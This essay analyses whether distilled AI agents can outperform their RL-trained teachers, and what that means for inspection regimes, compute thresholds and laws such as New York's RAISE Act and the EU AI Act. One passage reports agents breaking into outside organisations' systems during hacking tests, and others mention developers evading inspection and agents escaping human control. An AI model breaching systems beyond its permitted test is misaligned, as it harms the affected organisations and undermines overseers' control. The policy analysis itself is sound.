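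Changes in circumstances would distinguish the two explanations better than scores do. If outsiders lost access to frontier models, a company that only copies would stop improving and its lag would grow every month, while a company with less compute would continue as before. If the gap in compute doubled, the lag of the company with less compute would grow by log 2 / log 10 of a year, or between three and four months, while the copier would barely be affected as long as it could still afford fine-tuning. The increase in the lag from three months to four doesn't distinguish the explanations, because it is small and either could account for it.

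### Records and recycled outputs

There is no well-documented case in recent years of a model trained only by imitation setting a frontier record for agents. Imitation did set records earlier. In 2020, GPT-3 set several on language tasks after training only to predict text, most of it written by people. It had few strong machine competitors, so it could lead the field while still performing well below the people it imitated on many of those tasks. To set a record today, an imitator has to beat agents already trained with large amounts of RL.

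GPT-5, which led Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025, is more typical of recent record-holders. OpenAI disclosed little about how it made the model, but *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) describes training on web pages, licensed data, and material from people and models, followed by RL to teach it to reason. The lack of a pure imitator among the record-holders is only weak support for the ceiling, because nobody seems to have tried for the record with one built on a frontier-sized base model. The companies that can afford the strongest base models can also afford RL, and they have no commercial reason to leave it out.

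The use of model-written material in GPT-5 suggests that frontier developers may regularly train new models on the outputs of their older ones. Anthropic says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The evidence that they also train more capable successors this way is less direct. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, reports that OpenAI is turning to high-quality data generated by models, especially for programming. Lambert writes that frontier companies keep some models for internal use to generate training data. Millidge strongly suspects that Western companies use their previous generation of models to generate data for pretraining and midtraining, though he says he has no inside information.

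If developers train each new frontier model partly on outputs from an older, weaker one, students overtake their teachers with every generation. That would disprove the idea that learning from a weaker model limits a stronger one to its level. It wouldn't show that imitation produced the improvement, because the new model usually also has a better base model, more human data and more reinforcement learning. Developers may also filter or correct the old model's outputs before using them, which adds information the old model lacked.

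### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful evidence may already exist inside the leading companies. A developer that fine-tunes a new base model on an older agent's trajectories could save a copy before starting RL and publish a fair comparison between that copy and the older agent. If the older agent was the best in the world and the copy beat it, imitation and a stronger base model would have moved the frontier with no new RL. The developer would also have to disclose whether it had filtered the trajectories.

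If the copy failed to surpass the older agent, that would also be informative, provided its base model was clearly stronger than the older agent's. If several developers found that such copies surpassed their teachers only after RL, the ceiling claim would hold in the case where it is most likely to fail.

A second experiment could measure what distilled data adds to the finished agent by running the same RL twice from the same base model, once after fine-tuning it on a rival's trajectories and once after fine-tuning it on its own, selected by rejection sampling. If Millidge is right, the two agents should end up close together, though the second would cost more to train. If the first stayed well ahead however long the RL continued, distillation would be contributing more than a starting point.

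If a leading company withheld a model from the public for several months but kept reporting its scores, outsiders could learn how much other developers depend on copying from the progress those developers made in that period. The effect might take time to appear, because the developers could still learn from older models and from each other. Epoch or another independent group would need to track the accused companies separately from other open developers. It would also need to use private tests, since a model tuned for public benchmarks could seem to keep up when it had fallen behind.

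## What this means for inspecting the developers that produce teachers

A government that restricts agentic RL has to decide which developers to inspect. If imitators can't surpass their teachers, it needs to inspect only the few companies that run large-scale RL on agents, because every advance in agentic skill will happen there. The many companies and universities that only fine-tune won't have to open their code or their customers' data to inspectors. Inspections can also be more thorough, because a team that covers two companies has time to read training code and rerun parts of a training run.

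Developers already treat RL runs as a distinct source of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

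So both companies could single out RL work and stop it, and an inspector would need to be able to order that. But the pauses are weak evidence about where agentic skill comes from. An agent in an RL run acts in a live environment and can do damage there, whereas fine-tuning on stored trajectories involves no acting, even if it produces an equally capable agent. OpenAI's next pause, in September, also covered other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, so by then the company didn't regard RL as the only risky stage.

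### Two producers and eight imitators

Suppose ten developers build agents. A and B train theirs with a lot of RL, and the other eight use only imitation. On a test of 100 tasks, A's agent solves 60 and B's solves 55. The government sets 60 as the limit, and inspectors make sure that neither A nor B trains anything better.

If the ceiling is strict, no imitator can solve more than 60 tasks either. Copying usually loses some skill, so a student might keep 90% of its teacher's score and solve 54 tasks, and a student of that student would solve about 49. The government can therefore limit the best agent at all ten developers by inspecting two of them. If it later allows A to reach 70, it knows that no other developer will pass 70.

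Suppose a round of imitation takes six months and produces a student that solves two more tasks than its teacher. Before the limit, A was improving by ten tasks a year. By the time a student was ready, A solved five more tasks than the agent the student had copied, and so three more than the student. Anyone watching the scores would have concluded that imitators never catch up.

Once inspectors hold A at 60 tasks, the delay no longer keeps the imitator behind. The first students solve 62 tasks, their students solve 64, and after five rounds, or two and a half years, an uninspected imitator has an agent that solves 70. A steady lag behind an advancing frontier is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if the frontier stopped advancing.

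Some imitators can beat their teacher even if imitators are worse on average. Suppose students solve an average of three fewer tasks than their teacher, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three. Each student then has a 16% chance of beating the teacher, and the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − 0.84⁸, or about 75%. On average, the best of the eight solves 1.3 more tasks than the teacher. If all eight developers then copied the best student, they would be selecting among students much as a single developer selects among attempts.

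Real students have done much worse than this. The coding students in published comparisons scored 7 to 27 points below their teachers. With an average shortfall of 15 points and a standard deviation of five, the chance that any of the eight beats its teacher is about 1%. But most of those students were much smaller than their teachers, so these figures are weak evidence about a student with a strong base model.

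The gains might also run out. If the first round adds two tasks and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches four, and no student scores above 64. Gains from averaging out errors and from filtering the same teachers' attempts both run out in this way. Further gains need something new, such as teachers that fail in different ways, a stronger base model or fresh tasks with reliable tests. An inspector could look for all of these.

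### Signs an inspector could examine

An inspector could start with the training data by asking which agents produced it, how many trajectories each supplied and on which tasks. The inspector could then run those agents on a common test to see whether they fail on the same problems, since a student has more to gain from teachers whose failures differ.

An inspector can learn little from the number of teachers, because using many has become routine. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article, reports that most leading developers now train separate RL specialists in fields such as mathematics, code and agentic tasks, and distil them into one model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. The data would look similar whether a developer was merging specialists for convenience or hoping to pass the frontier.

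The strength of the base model is easier to measure. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model well before imitation, it needed only about 100 of Claude's trajectories to match the best score of a less prepared one. Inspectors could test each new base model by fine-tuning a copy on the same small set of trajectories and measuring the resulting agent. If it beat the agent that supplied the trajectories, the ceiling would have failed for that base model. A lower score wouldn't prove that the ceiling holds, since more data might improve the agent. Inspectors also couldn't infer a developer's plans from the test, because a strong base model is just as useful for an ordinary chatbot.

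Test environments are even more ambiguous. To train Marathoner, Zhang and colleagues turned 100,000 changes from 10,000 software projects into tasks, each with its own automatic tests. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They used these tasks first to collect successful attempts from a teacher and then for RL. In both stages, the same program, Harbor, set up the isolated workspaces, ran the agents, calculated the rewards and collected the results. Developers also use Harbor to evaluate finished agents. An inspector who found the tasks and the software couldn't tell whether the developer was preparing for imitation, RL or routine testing.

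Inspectors would learn more from logs of the attempts, because they could check whether a model was repeatedly learning from its own scored attempts, which is RL in substance. But ordinary product development can produce the same pattern. If customers accept or reject a coding agent's proposed changes, and the company trains the next version on the accepted ones, it has completed a round of filtering without building a test environment.

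On-policy distillation, the method most developers now use to merge their specialists, is especially hard to classify. The student makes its own attempt, and the teacher supplies the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote. Training then minimises

loss = E[Σₜ (log p_student(aₜ | hₜ) − log p_teacher(aₜ | hₜ))], with attempts drawn from the student

where aₜ is the student's token at step t and hₜ is everything before it. The loss is zero when the two models agree. If the student gives a 60% probability to repeating a failed search and the teacher gives it 5%, that choice contributes log(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes it less likely. The student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, which a better agent's recorded trajectories rarely contain.

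According to Hugging Face, developers like this method because it gives feedback on every token, while RL usually gives one score for a whole attempt. Qwen3's developers reported better results than with RL, using about a tenth of the computing time. As in RL, the logs would show a model repeatedly making attempts and learning from a program's scores. But these scores measure only how closely the student resembles its teacher, and a perfect student of one teacher would only match it. An inspector therefore has to find out what the scores measure to classify such a run.

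A developer could try to evade inspection by keeping incomplete records or dividing the work among companies in several countries, so inspectors would need ways to check what developers declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests rerunning declared computations, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closely resembles the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty.

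### What proposals and laws say about imitation

The ban on long-term planning agents that Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* doesn't depend on how an agent learned. They write that the incentive to escape human control arises for long-term planning agents in general, not only for those trained by RL, so a sufficiently capable imitator would fall under the ban. They add that "the resources required to build them should be subject to stringent controls", and in the abstract they name mandatory reporting and production controls as the means. A capable agent's trajectories would be a natural candidate for such controls, since another developer can build an agent from them. Cohen later suggested exempting systems that imitate people, which would leave human demonstrations outside the controls.

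MIRI's draft, like the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, counts fine-tuning as a training run. It therefore covers imitation, although neither the definitions nor the article on training mentions distillation. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would have to show them all its code and training data, so they could see whether the data included an agent's trajectories.

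Many imitation runs would stay below the lowest limit, 10²² FLOP. Marathoner's 40,820 trajectories had at most about 260,000 tokens each, so one pass over them would take at most about 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the limit. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. That reasoning works for a model trained from scratch, but an imitation run of the same size can start from a far more capable model that someone else has already trained.

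New York briefly had a law that dealt with distillation directly. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and some models distilled from them. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the distillation clause applied when a developer used a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities" and the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

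The amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Compute used for imitation therefore counts the same as compute used for RL, but nothing in the definition adds the teacher's compute to the student's.

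Even the old clause would have missed most imitation. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 NVIDIA H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens would cost about $100, and reaching $5 million would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause also applied only to students smaller than their teacher, so it might not have covered a student as large as its teacher, which has a better chance of surpassing that teacher.

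The new act requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for inspections of training runs either. Cooley notes that the amendments also dropped an annual independent audit.

The European Union counts more of the compute that goes into a student model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and according to one of the act's recitals, that total includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to do so.

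Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data hardly changes the result for imitation. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If a teacher with 35 billion active parameters writes three billion tokens, and the developer keeps the best billion, generation takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on the billion tokens kept takes another 1.8 × 10²⁰. The total is about 25,000 times below the threshold, so whether the rule applied would depend on the student's own pretraining. A developer that buys its data from a closed model may not know how many parameters the teacher has.

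### Teachers that are already public

Capable open-weight agents and collections of trajectories are already public, and inspecting A and B can't change that. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have open weights, so Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using them isn't feasible. Their draft would instead prevent large modifications to them.

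Western developers also learn from open models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* says that the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but started fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. The essay is partly advocacy, because Sequoia is a venture capital firm and wants American companies to have easier access to teachers. It cites a report by ATOM that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models by February 2026. That fits the assumption that a few producers supply everyone else, but American inspectors would have no authority over a producer in China.

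Supporters of inspecting only producers can reply that the aim is to stop the level of skill from rising, not to lower it. Sequoia makes a related point about business: if Chinese developers stopped releasing their strongest models, products built on the current ones would keep working but fall behind. A regulator might be satisfied with that outcome.

The strength of this reply depends on whether students can surpass their teachers. If they can't, the best public agent sets a permanent limit for anyone who has only public teachers. If students instead gain two tasks per round, they can start from a public agent and improve on it. An imitator that starts with a public agent solving 50 tasks needs six rounds to pass the limit of 60, but one that starts at 58 needs only two. Each release of a better public agent before inspections begin would then shorten the delay that inspections can impose.

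### When the spread of agents is the harm

A rule that permits AI tools but bans autonomous agents may be meant to limit the number of agents as well as the capability of the best one. In the example with a strict ceiling, the best agent never becomes more capable, but the number of developers with an agent rises from two to ten. If a moderately skilled agent is enough to run a fraud or break into a poorly defended network, each new operator adds a danger that inspecting A and B does not address.

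One reply is that copies tend to be weakest at the tasks that make agents most worrying, as Marathoner was on the longest and hardest projects. If a harm requires days of competent independent work, a copy may be much less dangerous than its teacher. But this reply doesn't apply to harms that need only ordinary competence, and copies will improve whenever their teachers do.

The purpose of the rule therefore matters. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about agents capable enough to evade human control, so for them the frontier is the right thing to watch. A mediocre copy might also fall outside the prohibition in *Keep the Future Human*, which covers only highly capable systems. But if the rule banned autonomous agents of any strength, all eight imitators would be breaking it, and inspectors who visited only A and B would miss most of the offenders.

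### Teachers outside the frontier

Lambert has observed that the best teacher may not be a frontier model, so a list of developers to inspect could miss its developer if the list is based on a ranking of the strongest models. Hugging Face notes that the specialist models that developers now merge into a student are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. Further RL in a single field makes them good teachers. A small company could train an excellent specialist in database repair, for example, without appearing on any list of frontier developers.

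Sometimes there is no separate teacher to list. In the final stage of its training, GLM-5 imitated an earlier version from the same line of models to recover skills that later RL had eroded. Cursor, which makes programming software, gave its Composer 2.5 model a hint about the desired behaviour, then trained the model without the hint to imitate the model with it. The improvement came from the hint, not from another developer's agent.

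A regulator could deal with part of this problem by defining producers by their work instead of their rank. The definition could cover anyone who does more than a set amount of agentic RL, and anyone whose models supply trajectories to other developers. To identify the second group, the regulator would need every developer to declare which models produced its training data. In the example with gains, these declarations would have shown an imitator becoming a teacher in the second round. They would cost much less than inspections, but the original policy was meant to leave most developers alone.

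### Comparing three policies

The table applies three policies to the ten developers.

| Policy | If the ceiling is strict | If students gain every round | If spread itself is the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect producers only | Controls the best agent with two inspections | Misses the best agent after the first round | No effect on copying |
| Inspect everyone above a compute threshold | Controls the best agent if A and B exceed the threshold | Catches imitators that train large base models, but misses cheap fine-tuning | Little effect |
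| Inspect producers and control the release of their trajectories and weights | Controls the best agent with two inspections, plus checks on releases | Slows imitators, but can't stop them from teaching each other | Limits new copying, but can't undo past releases |

One advantage of a compute threshold over a list of producers is that it would catch students built on strong base models, which are the most likely to surpass their teachers. Pretraining such a model takes a lot of compute even if the developer never runs RL. The threshold's weakness is that imitation itself takes little compute. *Position* argues that rules based on the scale of training are also insufficient for agents whose capabilities come mainly from computation at run time. A developer could improve a modest student's results by giving it many attempts and a good way of choosing among them, and no training threshold would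 detect the improvement.

Controlling releases addresses the spread of skill more directly. Sequoia Capital proposes that frontier developers sell training rights to verified companies. Access would be metered and audited, and it could lag behind the frontier and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. The firm wants to spread skill among American and allied companies, but inspectors could also use the access records to see which companies had learned from which teacher.

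Weights are easier to control than trajectories. Releasing a model's weights is a single decision that an inspector can review beforehand, although nobody can reverse it afterwards. Trajectories leave the company whenever a customer uses the agent, because the customer's software can record what the agent does. If Anthropic's accusation about fraudulent accounts is correct, outsiders can collect trajectories in bulk despite a ban. Release controls would give A and B power over who may compete with them and deprive independent researchers of the open models they study.

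None of the three policies, as stated, covers the case where an imitator passes its teacher. A regulator could add a rule that makes a developer subject to inspection if its agent clearly outscores its declared teachers on a private test with the same tools and number of attempts. In the example with a strict ceiling, no imitator would ever outscore its teachers, so inspectors would still visit two developers. If a different imitator took the lead in every round, they would have to visit all ten after eight rounds.
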